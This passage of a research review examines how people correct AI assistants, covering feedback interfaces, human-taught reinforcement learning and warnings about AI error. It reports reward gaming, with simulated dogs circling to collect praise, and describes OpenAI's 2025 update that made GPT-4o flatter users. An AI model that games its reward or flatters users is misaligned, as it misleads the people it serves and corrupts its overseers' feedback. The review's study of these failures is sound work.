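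Other researchers have not always found this effect. *Let's Talk about Dialogue* reports experiments with spoken conversation in which people aligned with computers and humans to the same degree. They aligned no more with a robotic voice than with a humanlike one, although people had rated the robotic voice as less competent. *The Partner Modelling Questionnaire* (2023) notes that findings in this area are inconsistent.

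The effect may in any case be out of date. *A model of rational interlocutors* (2026) argues that it should weaken with language models, because people no longer think of them as poor users of language. Data from real conversations fit this. Blevins (2026), in *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, studied thousands of conversations with ChatGPT and measured alignment as

P(user uses a word, given that the assistant has just used it) − P(user uses that word in any reply)

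In English, users were on average about 14 percentage points more likely than usual to use a common noun that ChatGPT had just used (0.141). In two collections of conversations between people, the figures ranged from 0.103 to 0.132. Users also matched ChatGPT's small grammatical words, such as articles and pronouns, about as much as people match each other's. The comparison is rough because the conversations covered different topics, but there is no sign that users adapted their wording to ChatGPT as heavily as Branigan's participants did to a computer they believed was limited.

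Reusing the assistant's words usually makes a correction easier to follow, because the assistant can match them to the passage. It can also repeat the assistant's errors. If the assistant mentions a foundation's grant that doesn't exist, and Karim asks it to shorten "the sentence about the foundation's grant", he has written as if the grant were real.

### Less polite, but no less informative

The closest evidence on specificity comes from customer service. Zhang and Yu (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, compared messages that people sent to human agents with messages that they sent to chatbots based on language models. A language model scored each message from 1 to 5 on six qualities:

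| Quality of the message | Score with human agents, relative to chatbots |
|---|---|
| Politeness and formality | +14.5% |
| Grammar | +5.3% |
| Variety of vocabulary | +1.4% |
| Informativeness | −0.5% (not significant) |
| Clarity | −0.5% (not significant) |
| Strength of emotion | −0.9% (not significant) |

Informativeness here meant giving actionable or detailed information that would help resolve the issue, which is close to what this report calls specific feedback. People were ruder and sloppier with the chatbots but gave them just as much of this information. These figures support neither the prediction that people explain more when writing to a human nor the prediction that they send a machine only keywords and leave out the details.

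However, Zhang and Yu studied people explaining what they needed at the start of a conversation. Someone who wants a refund has to say what she bought, whether she is talking to a chatbot or a human, but a user correcting a draft can just write "try again". Zhang and Yu also did not assign people to chatbots or humans at random, so the two groups may have had different problems.

A small experiment, reported in PsyPost's *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human*, did vary what people believed about the same program. In it, 22 adults talked to two identical chatbots, one introduced as "Chatbot D12" and the other as a human research assistant called Sam, and disclosed more to "Sam". But the questions were about their health, work and social lives, and people may tell a human more about themselves without explaining a mistake any better. Telling people they are talking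 to a human is also a much stronger intervention than calling an AI a teammate.

Users may change how they think of an assistant during a conversation. Schneider, Casanova Flores and Kranz (2024), in *Exploring Human-LLM Conversations*, analysed chat logs from 2023 and found that from the second message onwards people wrote more as they would to a person, by some measures. For example, they said "please" and "thank you" more often in the second message than in the first. Schneider and colleagues conjecture that people begin with a machine in mind and switch when they read a fluent, humanlike reply. They may be right, but the logs can't show this, because a second message could differ from the first even if the user's mental model stayed the same. A user can't thank the assistant before it has done anything, and she can write less once the conversation contains her original request.

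So framing seems to affect people's politeness more reliably than the amount of useful information they give. This conclusion is tentative because only part of the evidence involves language models and none of it measures the quality of corrections.

### Four barriers to good feedback

Other obstacles may matter more than framing. Sharma and colleagues note that fewer than 4% of about a million logged ChatGPT conversations contained any feedback, and that some of it was as brief as "wrong". Many of those conversations presumably needed no correction. Still, people often give each other detailed feedback at work and in school, so the researchers wanted to know why users rarely give it to an assistant.

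Eleven of the 16 people they interviewed were experienced users from technology companies and universities. The other five, who included teachers and retired people, mostly used assistants for simpler things such as factual questions and clothing recommendations. Sharma and colleagues analysed the interviews using the philosopher Paul Grice's principles of cooperative conversation, which ask people to be relevant, truthful and clear, and to say as much as necessary but no more. They identified four barriers, each with a contribution from both sides:

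| Barrier | What the assistant does | What the user does |
|---|---|---|
| Common ground | Loses track of the goal | Gives up or starts a new conversation |
| Verifiability | Invents facts or sources | Passes on the output unchecked |
| Communication | Fails to ask what an unclear request means | Struggles to express what is wrong |
| Informativeness | Leaves things out or makes changes nobody wanted | Writes only "try again" or "that's not right" |

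Ten of the 16 complained that assistants lose the context. People also had trouble finding the words. One said, "I know what I want, but I don't have the right adjectives". Another missed being able to see confusion in a listener's eyes. The researchers cite a 2023 study by Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, *Why Johnny Can't Prompt*, in which even technically skilled people who were not AI experts struggled to turn their goals into effective first instructions.

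Some of the inexperienced users had a more basic problem. One had not known that users could give the assistant feedback, and another pointed out that ChatGPT had never asked for any. They did not know that a user can reply to a bad answer and get a better one, which is part of a functional mental model. A person could lack that knowledge whether she thought of the assistant as an agent or a tool.

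The barriers are a sensible way to organise what people said, but interviews can't show how common each one is or whether it causes poor feedback. For instance, someone may start a new conversation because the assistant has lost the context, or because starting over has worked well before.

### Comments in the margin

In their second study, Sharma and colleagues built an interface called FeedbackGPT to lower these barriers. It looked like ChatGPT, but users could highlight part of a reply in green or red and attach a comment, as in a shared document. They could undo a step, compare two versions side by side, reuse common instructions with one click, and ask the assistant how it had interpreted their feedback. A panel displayed questions to help them turn a vague reaction into an instruction, and a checker suggested improvements to a message before they sent it. The researchers did not change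 the underlying model, GPT-4o.

Twenty people completed two writing tasks, one with ChatGPT and one with FeedbackGPT, in random order. They spent at least 20 minutes on each. They chose from a fellowship application, a neighbourhood grant proposal and a five-minute pitch, all of which depended on personal details that the assistant had no access to. The researchers marked each feedback message for three of the four qualities of good feedback. They measured the fourth, continuing over time, by average message length.

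| | ChatGPT | FeedbackGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-referenced messages | 32% | 58% |
| Actionable messages | 66% | 91% |
| Clearly articulated messages | 78% | 85% (difference not significant) |
| Average length of a message, in characters | 242 | 585 |
| Users' rating of their productivity (1–5) | 3.63 | 3.65 |
| Users' rating of the output (1–5) | 3.87 | 3.91 |

The result for actionable feedback is the most convincing. The gain was 25 percentage points, and its standard error implies a 95% interval of roughly 16 to 34 points. For goal-referenced feedback, the interval is about 5 to 47 points, so the true gain could be small. The interface may also affect clarity, but the measured gain was 7 points, with an interval of about −10 to +24, so 20 people were too few to distinguish a slight loss from a substantial improvement.

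Length is a strange measure of whether feedback continues over time, because a single long complaint would score better than five short, well-chosen corrections. The character count may also include text that users didn't type. When a user highlighted a passage, FeedbackGPT added it to her message along with her comment, and the researchers don't say whether they excluded these passages from the count. If they didn't, a user who highlighted a 170-character sentence and typed "too vague" would be counted as writing about 180 characters when she had typed nine. Two such sentences per message would account for almost the whole difference between the interfaces (585 − 242 = 343). The doubling in length is therefore weak evidence that people wrote more.

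The highlighted passages probably raised the actionable score too, but in this case they do make the feedback more useful. "Too vague" helps the assistant much more when it comes with the sentence in question, whether the user typed that sentence or selected it. One participant liked being able to comment on specific parts without having to "manually copy things and explain everything". However, the people who scored the messages could probably tell which interface many of them came from, and they may have expected FeedbackGPT's to be better.

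Some of the marking also depends on what counts as good feedback. Sharma and colleagues give "trim to 950 words" as an example of a vague message that people still wrote with FeedbackGPT. As an instruction to a tool, though, it is quite exact, and it refers to the goal, because the tasks had a limit of 1,000 words. A writing teacher might still call it vague because it doesn't say what to cut, but a user who doesn't mind which sentences go has nothing to add.

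The study also doesn't show that better feedback produced better writing. Participants rated the two sets of output almost equally, and the researchers report no independent assessment of the texts. Nine of the 20 participants felt that the burden of giving the right feedback was still on them. One said that commenting took more mental effort but left them more productive and in control. But when asked to compare FeedbackGPT with ChatGPT, participants agreed that FeedbackGPT made giving feedback easier.

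The test was also too short to show much about some of the barriers. ChatGPT lost track of the goal in only about 1.5% of turns, although this was the most common complaint in the interviews. Interviewees described losing the context in long sessions, where they might spend hours re-explaining things. Unclear communication and the wrong amount of information from the assistant were also rare, at under 6% of turns with either interface. Only unverifiable content was common, at about half of all turns.

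Sharma and colleagues suggest that users treated ChatGPT as a tool to instruct, while FeedbackGPT felt more like a shared conversation. One participant said FeedbackGPT felt more human "because you can point somewhere and they know what you're talking about". But the researchers changed the interface, not the framing. If FeedbackGPT did seem more like an agent, that impression may have resulted from users being able to point at things, rather than caused their better feedback.

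### Rewriting "improve the flow"

Suppose Ruth is preparing a version of the charity's summary for donors. The second paragraph reports that spending rose by a fifth. The third thanks the volunteers and welcomes a new minibus driver. The fourth begins "Her wages account for most of the increase". Ruth feels that something is wrong and types "improve the flow".

The assistant could shorten the sentences, add "however" and "moreover", or rewrite everything, including the figures. Ruth could write a more helpful correction: "Donors will read this to find out why spending rose. The second paragraph gives the rise, but the reason doesn't come until the fourth, after the thanks. Move the thanks to the end and change nothing else."

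Her opening sentence makes the feedback goal-referenced because it explains what the summary has to achieve, and her last sentence makes it actionable. The feedback is clearly articulated because she identifies each paragraph by its number or content, so the assistant doesn't have to guess what "flow" means. She still has to follow up because, in the new version, "Her wages" comes before any mention of the driver. She adds, "The order is right now. In the third paragraph, change 'Her wages' to 'The new driver's wages'."

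Her first message is about 200 characters long, shorter than the average feedback message to ChatGPT in the experiment. She explains its purpose, as one might to a colleague, and words it as exactly as a command to a tool. It doesn't rely on anything said at a meeting, and adding "please" would not make it less clear.

Most of Ruth's work was noticing that the reason came too late. She could then have moved the paragraph herself in a few seconds, and several interviewees preferred to make such repairs by hand. The message would save her time if a dozen summaries had the same fault.

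## What the system makes of a correction

A correction works only if the system treats it as the user meant it. Ruth meant her message about paragraph order to apply to one summary for donors. If the assistant had started moving the thanks to the end of everything she wrote, the result would have been worse, even though her message was just as clear. Researchers were studying mismatches like this twenty years ago, using programs much simpler than language models. People could correct these programs only with rewards and punishments.

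### A reward bar in a virtual kitchen

In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions and gradually changes its behaviour to collect more reward. The reward usually comes from a rule written by a programmer, such as a point for winning a game. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal, 2006), 18 people supplied the reward by hand while teaching Sophie, a simulated robot, to bake a cake. They dragged a bar towards green to send a positive message or towards red to send a negative one, and could click on an object to show that the message was about that object. The program treated every message as a score for Sophie's latest action or the state of the kitchen, whether or not the person had clicked on an object.

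The instructions described the messages as feedback, but many people used them to tell Sophie what to do next. Fifteen of the 18 rewarded the empty bowl or the empty baking tray while it was still on the shelf and Sophie had done nothing with it to deserve praise. They apparently meant "use this one", but the program credited Sophie's most recent action, such as turning to face the shelf.

On average, about 70% of people's rewards were positive. Most people gave more praise than blame even in the first quarter of the training, before Sophie was behaving correctly. Thomaz and colleagues suggest that people wanted to encourage her, or that they gave up on negative messages because she didn't visibly react. But the program could not recognise encouragement, so praise after a mistake made her more likely to repeat it.

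People did learn something about the program by using it. Many stopped clicking on objects once they noticed that it made no difference, and they gave more rewards when they saw that Sophie was improving. All but one succeeded in teaching her. In another paper, *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz and Breazeal (2006) changed the program so that people could guide its next action as well as judge its last one. In a second user study, the program learned significantly better on several measures.

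### A dog that never goes indoors

Encouragement can also go wrong in a more surprising way. Suppose a teacher wants a robot dog to step from the lawn onto a path and then go through the front door. She gives it +1 each time it steps onto the path and −0.5 each time it steps off. Going through the door earns another +1 and ends the lesson. She means these numbers as "right", "wrong" and "right". But if the dog's program simply collects as much reward as it can, it will find that stepping off the path and back on again earns

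−0.5 + 1 = +0.5.

Ten of these loops earn 5 points, whereas going indoors earns 1 point and ends the lesson. The dog therefore never finishes.

Reinforcement learning programs usually value later rewards a little less than immediate ones. If each step of delay multiplies the value of a reward by *γ*, then looping forever is worth

(−0.5 + *γ*) / (1 − *γ*²)

to a dog standing on the path. With *γ* = 0.9 this comes to about 2.1, which is still more than the 1 point for going indoors. The teacher could solve the problem by changing the penalty from −0.5 to −1, because the loop would no longer earn anything.

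*People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) tested whether people avoid creating such loops. In the study, 39 people watched 24 virtual dogs each make a single move in a small garden, and responded to each move on a scale from a mild electric shock to a few treats. Thirty-six of them gave responses that would have let a dog profit by going in circles. For the longer loops, the researchers counted only combinations of scolding and praise that the participant had said a dog would like better than nothing, so these people had not simply assumed that a scolding would cancel out the praise.

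Another 180 people each trained one of six programs over ten simulated days. Two of the programs treated feedback as evidence of what the teacher wanted, and four tried to collect as much of it as possible. People taught all six to stay on the path about equally well, but only the first two reliably learned to go into the house. The other four kept walking about and collecting praise, and people did not reduce their rewards in response. The pattern was similar when the pictures showed a child instead of a dog.

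Ho and colleagues also simulated a teacher who gave a large reward for entering the house from the path and punished only steps into the garden or backwards. This teacher succeeded with all six programs. A participant who realised that the dog was collecting rewards could have done the same, but watching the program for ten days was apparently not enough to make this clear. Knowing how the program worked would probably have helped, although the experiment did not test this. It may be easier to notice that a button does nothing, as Sophie's teachers did, than to work out that praise is causing the problem.

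### Praise as a prediction and praise as a comparison

Engineers had already designed programs that treat feedback as a comment on behaviour instead of a quantity to accumulate. TAMER, which Bradley Knox and Peter Stone introduced in 2009, learns to predict the trainer's feedback. Let *H(s, a)* be the feedback it expects for taking action *a* in situation *s*. In a simple version, after receiving feedback *h* it moves this prediction part of the way towards *h*:

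new *H(s, a)* = *H(s, a)* + *α* × (*h* − *H(s, a)*)

where *α* is between 0 and 1. It then chooses whichever action has the highest *H*. TAMER would get the robot dog indoors, because it looks only at the feedback for the next action. On the path, it would compare +1 for going through the door with −0.5 for stepping onto the lawn.

TAMER assumes that a trainer responds to the same action in the same way, however the learner has been behaving. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, showed that this is false. They asked people online to train a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing some green squares. In the last round, every dog took the same detour, which avoided the green squares but wasn't the shortest route. People rated its first step on a scale from −50 to 50:

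| What the dog had done in earlier rounds | Average feedback for the first step of the detour |
|---|---|
| Walked through the green squares | +9.8 |
| Taken the same detour | −18.3 |
| Taken the shortest permitted route | −10.8 |

The researchers therefore designed COACH, a program that treats feedback as an estimate of *advantage*:

*A(s, a)* = *Q(s, a)* − *V(s)*

Here *Q(s, a)* is how well things will turn out if the learner takes action *a* and then behaves as it usually does. *V(s)* is how well they will turn out if it behaves as usual from the start. Suppose that walking through the green squares is worth 2, the detour 6 and the shortest permitted route 10. For a dog that usually walks through the green squares, the detour has an advantage of 6 − 2 = +4, so it deserves praise. For a dog that usually takes the shortest route, the advantage is 6 − 10 = −4, so the same detour deserves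 blame.

This explains why people praised a dog that had improved. It doesn't explain why they gave a clearly negative response to the dog that took the detour every time, since the formula gives 6 − 6 = 0 for that dog. Perhaps they lost patience because it wasn't improving.

The same reward can have opposite effects in the two programs. Suppose a robot controlled by TAMER predicts a reward of 5 for staying still and 4 for moving forward. It stays still, and the trainer gives it +1 to show approval. If *α* is 0.5, its prediction for staying still falls to 5 + 0.5 × (1 − 5) = 3, so it moves forward next time. COACH makes an action more likely after any positive feedback, so a robot controlled by COACH would become more likely to stay still. MacGlashan and colleagues produced this kind of unlearning in a real robot running TAMER, but their trainer was one of the researchers, so the demonstration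 doesn't show how well ordinary users would do with COACH.

COACH also relies on the trainer's mental model, because it treats praise as meaning "better than usual". A trainer who is mistaken about what the robot usually does will therefore give misleading feedback. Someone who presses a reward button also has to rely on the program to infer what the reward was for, whereas someone adjusting a radio station word by word knows which word she has changed.

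### This conversation, the next one and the next model

Users of chat assistants can put their corrections into words, which removes much of this ambiguity. Ruth can type "move the thanks to the end" and doesn't have to express it as a number. But she may not know how long the correction will last or whom it will affect, because it can have three different destinations:

| Where the correction goes | What changes | Whom it affects |
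|---|---|---|
| The current conversation | The text that the model uses to write its next reply | The same user, in that conversation |
| A stored memory or instruction | A note that the product adds to later conversations | The same user, until somebody changes or deletes the note |
| Training data | The model itself | Possibly everyone who uses a later version |

Within a conversation, a correction becomes part of the text the model uses to write each later reply, but the model itself stays the same. In a very long conversation, the correction may drop out of that text, or other instructions may outweigh it.

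Karim's note asking the assistant to take more care with figures next year could end up in any of these places. If it stays only in the conversation, it won't help with next year's accounts. If the product has a memory, it might store the note, but "take more care" doesn't specify what to do differently. "Add up every column again before giving a total" would be more useful to store. If the developer used the conversation for training, the note might have a tiny effect on a later model, but Karim couldn't know whether it did.

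The wording of a challenge can affect the reply, even in the current conversation. *I look at it as the king of knowledge* (Adnin and Das, 2024) describes a blind user who asked an image-description app about a picture of a man with a dog, which the app called a Rottweiler and a guide dog. When the user asked whether it was sure about the breed, he got another confident answer. He then wrote "Prove to me that it's a guide dog", and the reply revealed that the app had only assumed this from the man's white cane. One exchange can't show that asking for evidence generally works better than asking "are you sure?", but here it gave the user something he could judge for himself.

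### Corrections typed for the future

In early 2024, Adnin and Das interviewed 19 blind people about how they used AI assistants and how they thought the tools worked. Some believed the assistants stored users' conversations and learned from them. One participant, Carla, was annoyed when an assistant expressed pity for her blindness. She typed out why this was inappropriate "in the hopes that that would be incorporated in the future".

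She had a practical reason to type it. ChatGPT's buttons for rating answers had no labels that a screen reader could read aloud, so many of the participants didn't know what they were for. Earlier research had found that sighted users thought ChatGPT learned from these ratings. The missing labels led the blind participants to a different idea. They could return to their old conversations and assumed that ChatGPT would use the corrections in them, so they put considerable work into correcting it.

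Carla's mental model, which Adnin and Das treat as flawed, was partly right. Some AI companies do train models on users' conversations, depending on the product and the user's settings. Her mistake, if she made one, was to expect her message to lead reliably to a later improvement. She couldn't find out whether a developer had used it, and even if one had, her next conversation might well have been with an unchanged model.

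The opposite belief, that nothing carries over, can also waste corrections. A user who holds it may type the same instruction every week when she could save it once. She may also assume that a complaint disappears when she closes the window, and include private details that a company later uses for training.

### How much feedback users give

Developers can learn from typed corrections only if people type them. Sharma and colleagues report feedback in just 3.8% of conversations (38,992 of 1.02 million). But the total presumably includes many conversations in which the user sent a single message and so could not have commented on a reply.

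Sharma and colleagues attribute the figure to *WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which counted only conversations with more than one exchange. The researchers used GPT-4 to look for signs of satisfaction or dissatisfaction in 148,715 conversations with ChatGPT. It found dissatisfaction in 13,582 and satisfaction in 5,447, together about 12.8%. The true share is slightly lower if some conversations contained both, because those would be counted twice.

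People who read the conversations found much more feedback. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled every user message after the first in about 100 conversations. In the 34 from WildChat, the collection that Shi and colleagues used, 30 of the 34 second messages contained feedback, as did 85 of the 86 messages from the fifth onwards. Most of it was negative, but Liu and colleagues counted as negative any rephrased request and any request for something the answer had left out, such as "Could you label the y-axis?", which the user may not think of as a correction.

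This sample is small, but it suggests that automatic counts miss a lot. When Liu and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model, on fully labelled conversations, it found only 36% of the feedback. Users may therefore correct assistants more often than the 3.8% implies, although many of their corrections are probably too vague to be very useful.

### Whether training on corrections helps

Developers can use a correction to train a model without asking anyone to rate it. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) describes a method that builds on a model's existing ability to use a reply within a conversation. Suppose a user replies that the total is wrong because it leaves out wages. The method calculates how likely the model would have been to choose each word of its answer if it had seen this reply first, then trains the model to move towards those probabilities without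 seeing the reply. Training on WildChat conversations this way improved the models on standard instruction-following tests without making them worse at other things.

Liu and colleagues had less success with another method. They collected 20,000 conversations in which a user had given negative feedback and asked a stronger model for better answers. In one version, the stronger model saw only the original request. In the other, it also saw the first answer and the user's feedback. They then trained two small models, Vicuna and Mistral, on each set of answers. These are the scores after training on WildChat conversations:

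| | Answers written without the feedback | Answers written with the feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, short questions (MT-Bench) | 6.4 | 6.9 |
| Mistral, short questions (MT-Bench) | 5.8 | 6.3 |
| Vicuna, longer and harder questions (WildBench) | 28.0 | 23.4 |
| Mistral, longer and harder questions (WildBench) | 51.7 | 31.8 |

Training on the feedback improved the models' answers to short questions but worsened their answers on the harder test. Liu and colleagues suggest that the harder questions already state exactly what the user wants. A model trained on corrections may have learned to guess at unstated wishes, which would hurt its answers when there are none.

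The way researchers measure improvement can also hide the value of a correction. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, planted errors in good answers to 500 difficult requests. One error made a database command delete every account instead of only the inactive ones. A model then revised each answer with or without feedback from a simulated user. With feedback, a large model fixed 96% of the errors, up from 86% without it, and a small model fixed 78%, up from 43%.

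The researchers then used another language model as a judge to compare the two revisions, as developers often do to save human effort. For the large model's revisions, the judge chose the one made without feedback 38% of the time and the one made with feedback 27% of the time, and rated the rest as ties. When only the revision made with feedback had fixed the error, the judge chose it just 55% of the time. Its choices apparently reflected other differences between the answers and often missed whether the error had been fixed.

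Don-Yehiya and colleagues suspected that a model that can't find an error alone is also worse at recognising when it has been fixed. They had the large model judge the small model's revisions, using only cases where the revision succeeded because of the feedback. The large model chose the corrected answer 88% of the time when it had been able to fix the same error alone, but 72% of the time when it had needed feedback. If this holds more generally, users' corrections are most valuable for the errors that an automatic judge is most likely to overlook.

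The other studies have the same problem. Shi and colleagues found that GPT-4 did not reliably favour answers that suited what users had asked for until the researchers gave it a checklist of those wishes. Liu and colleagues used an automatic scorer to compare answers written with and without the user's feedback. In one set of conversations, it rated the answers written with feedback higher only 19% of the time when it was not given the feedback, and 48% when it was. Withholding the feedback from the scorer therefore explains much of the poor result, but even when the scorer had it, the answers written with feedback did no better than the others.

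Don-Yehiya and colleagues also tested 1,000 pieces of feedback from real conversations. The large model's success rate rose from 70% to 89% and the small model's from 26% to 53%. These figures are less convincing because an automatic judge decided whether each revision had dealt with the feedback, and on this data its decisions agreed only weakly with those of human readers. A revision could also count as a success for following a user's mistaken correction, for example if Ruth had told the assistant to replace a correct total with a wrong one.

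Many corrections shouldn't go into training. Before this test, a language model sorted the feedback and marked only 48% of it as applicable to everyone who asked the same question. The rest was more personal, such as when a user asks for a pasta recipe and then explains that it should be vegan. That correction is useful in the current conversation, and perhaps in a stored memory, but a developer who trained on it carelessly would make the model give vegan recipes to everyone who asked for pasta.

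### Thumbs up for flattery

A rating is even more ambiguous than a typed correction, because it doesn't include a reason. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more flattering. The updated model praised poor ideas and encouraged users' doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published that May, OpenAI said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. It also noted that users' ratings can favour more agreeable answers. OpenAI had changed several things at once, so the case doesn't show how much of the flattery came from the ratings.

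Ratings could train a program to make errors that users don't notice. Suppose ten trustees receive a cheerful summary of their charity's accounts that includes an invented grant. Seven miss the error and press thumbs up, while three notice it and press thumbs down. Another ten receive an accurate summary showing that the charity has overspent. Five appreciate this and press thumbs up, while five are annoyed and press thumbs down. A program trained to collect thumbs up would learn to write the cheerful summary, because it got seven and the accurate one got five, even though nobody meant to reward the invented grant.

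Some users also approve of answers that a developer would not want to encourage. Liu and colleagues found that people sometimes praised an assistant for answering requests it should have refused, or to coax it into carrying on. Such users say "great job" to get the next answer, much as people used praise to get Sophie to pick up the bowl.

Before the release, a few expert testers told OpenAI that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company's automatic tests looked good and the users who tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI released the update and later wrote that this had been the wrong decision.

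## Interface designs that aim at better checking and clearer feedback

An interface that made users examine answers more closely before approving them might have helped expose the problem with OpenAI's flattering update. Collecting more ratings from the users who tried it probably would not have. Designers can try to encourage closer checking by changing how the assistant presents itself, warning people about errors, showing them past failures, or making them stop and examine part of the work. A good design leads people to accept fewer wrong answers without rejecting many more right ones, and it takes little effort to use. Few researchers have measured all three outcomes.

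### Changing how the assistant presents itself

In 2024 Kim, Liao and colleagues compared first-person and impersonal expressions of doubt in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, an experiment in which 404 people answered medical questions, some of them with help from a fictional search engine based on a language model. When the search engine used phrases such as "I'm not sure, but...", people agreed with it less often and got more questions right. An exploratory analysis suggested that people did better because they accepted fewer of the wrong answers, although they still accepted some. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but..." had similar but weaker effects, which were not statistically significant.

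Saying "I" makes a program sound more like an agent, but in this experiment it was associated with less reliance, possibly because readers can take "it's not clear" as a remark about medicine rather than about the search engine. A designer who removed every "I" to make people more careful might therefore remove a useful signal. However, the experiment is weak evidence that the pronoun itself matters, because one effect can be statistically significant and another not, even when the difference between them isn't significant.

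A more unusual design shows users what the assistant supposedly values. In *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks*, Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues (2026) asked 149 people in India and the United States to write two short texts, such as a description of a favourite food or a request to a boss for two weeks' leave. As they typed, GPT-4o suggested up to ten words at a time, which they could accept by pressing Tab. Some people first saw a bar chart of the AI's values, including the importance it gave to family, work and religion. The researchers made the chart by repeatedly asking GPT-4o 15 questions from the World Values Survey.

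The AI supplied 36% of the final text for people who saw no chart and 24% for people who saw the chart just before writing. In two other versions, people answered the survey questions themselves and then saw the AI's values, either alone or next to their own. Neither of these versions reduced the AI's share significantly. Gao and colleagues' main result, a 20% reduction, is an average over all three versions.

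The chart also may not have caused the one clear reduction. People who saw no chart answered the survey before they wrote, while the group with the clear reduction answered it afterwards. The reduction might instead have come from starting to write without first answering 15 questions about one's values. The fairest comparison is between the two groups that took the survey first and then saw either no chart or the AI's values alone, and they did not differ significantly.

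We can't tell from this experiment whether errors fell too. A description of a favourite food has no right answer, and the experiment measured how much text came from the AI and how similar the texts were. People who saw the chart just before writing produced more varied texts, which is a benefit if the worry is that AI makes everyone write alike. But most of the suggestions had nothing to do with the values on the chart, so the chart gave people little help in deciding which ones to reject.

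### Two warnings with different results

Many chat assistants display a notice that they can make mistakes. Two groups of psychologists tested such warnings and reached nearly opposite conclusions.

In *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026), participants played doctors diagnosing an invented disease from pictures of tissue. For half of them, a sample was positive if most of its cells were dark, and for the other half if most were light. Everyone practised until they could apply their rule. An AI then labelled 60 samples for them. It was wrong about all ten samples with one particular mix of cells, 60% of one colour and 40% of the other, and right about the other 50.

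The first experiment, with 175 students, compared two ways of describing the AI's accuracy with no information at all. In the second and third, with 198 and 243 people, the warning was more general: AI systems "are not infallible" and can be biased. These are the shares of the ten misleading samples that people got wrong while the AI was on:

| | Warned | Not warned |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, "20% of the recommendations" are wrong | 13% | 29% |
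| Experiment 1, "80% of the recommendations" are correct | 20% | 29% |
| Experiment 2, general warning | 17% | 30% |
| Experiment 3, the same general warning | 32% | 35% |

Vicente and Matute conclude that designers should stress an AI's risk of error more than its accuracy. The figures give some support for this, but the effects of the two wordings in the first experiment did not differ significantly. The only clear difference was between people who read "20% wrong" and people who read nothing about accuracy, and it appeared only in the second half of the samples with AI advice.

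In the third experiment, the warning that had worked in the second made no significant difference while the AI was on. People who worked without the AI got only 4% of the misleading samples wrong, far fewer than people who used it with the warning. The AI did help with the mirror-image samples, cutting errors from 13% to between 3% and 5%. Over all 60 samples, though, people with the AI made errors on about 6% and people without it on about 3%.

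In a final round without the AI, people who had used it still repeated its mistake. The unwarned group got 24% of those samples wrong and the warned group 15%, compared with 6% for people who had never had the AI. Vicente and Matute take this as evidence that the warning limited how much of the AI's bias people picked up. The warning may have had that effect, but the warned and unwarned groups again did not differ significantly.

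The warnings at least don't seem to have made people reject much more of the AI's correct advice. In the first experiment, every group followed almost all of it. Even on the hardest samples, the "20% wrong" group rejected only 7% of it, compared with 5% for people without a warning.

*Interacting with fallible AI* (Peters and Scharlau, 2025) reports four experiments with 131 people in total. Some participants sorted abstract shapes into two types, using rules they had to work out from examples. Others judged whether pictures were photographs or AI-generated. Everyone did the task alone first and then, at least a day later, with suggestions from a pretend AI. The AI was right about 90% of the time at the start and the end, but its accuracy fell to 75%, 60% and then 45% in the middle. About half the participants read that they should stay cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on the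 AI, and that human intuition is a useful guide to when an AI is wrong.

The researchers measured performance with *d′*, which shows how well someone tells two categories apart, regardless of which answer they tend to favour. A *d′* of 0 means the person is guessing. The AI's suggestions raised *d′* by 0.85 for people given the sceptical instruction and by 0.89 for the others. Peters and Scharlau write in their summary that the instruction "rather worsens" performance, but in their discussion they describe no change with a slight tendency to worsen, which fits the figures better. The instruction seemed to help in one of the four experiments.

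Their counts of accepted suggestions make the size of the effect easier to see:

| | Sceptical instruction | Neutral instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted wrong suggestions | 44.2% | 46.0% |
| Accepted right suggestions | 85.1% | 85.9% |
| Right answers overall | 79.2% | 79.4% |

The sceptical group accepted slightly fewer suggestions, both right and wrong. Because right suggestions were about four times as common as wrong ones, the group lost more by rejecting right suggestions than it gained by rejecting wrong ones. A person who accepted every suggestion would have got 79.7% right, so neither group's judgement improved on the AI's accuracy.

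### Why the warnings worked differently

The most important difference is probably how well people could check the AI's suggestions. Vicente and Matute's participants could tell from the cells when the AI was wrong, since people working without it nearly always answered correctly, so a warning only had to make them look. Peters and Scharlau's participants had an average *d′* of 0.95 when they worked alone, which corresponds to about 68% right answers for someone who doesn't favour either category. The AI got 80% right, so replacing randomly chosen suggestions with their own answers would have left them with fewer right answers, as happened to Karim when he answered 20 random questions about the accounts himself.

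The errors also differed in how predictable they were. Vicente and Matute's AI always failed on the same kind of sample, so an alert person could learn which samples it would get wrong. In the Paderborn experiments the errors occurred at random, so people could notice only that the AI was getting worse. They did notice this, and their trust fell and their distrust rose when the AI was at its worst, but once it had recovered they performed no better with it than they had before.

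The comparison groups differed too. Vicente and Matute's unwarned participants read nothing about errors. Peters and Scharlau told even their neutral group that the AI might make errors, so they tested whether a stronger warning does more than a mild one. A first warning may well help even if a second adds nothing.

None of this explains why Vicente and Matute's own warning worked in one experiment but barely did in the next, when the task was almost identical. Averaged over the two experiments, the warning reduced errors on the misleading samples by about 8 percentage points, which seems a better guess at its real effect than either result alone.

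People may also forget a warning that they read only once. Peters and Scharlau cite a 2024 study by Bo and colleagues in which a disclaimer that stayed on the screen did reduce over-reliance. They suggest that repetition may be what matters, but neither set of experiments compared a permanent warning with one shown only once.

### Letting people watch the assistant fail

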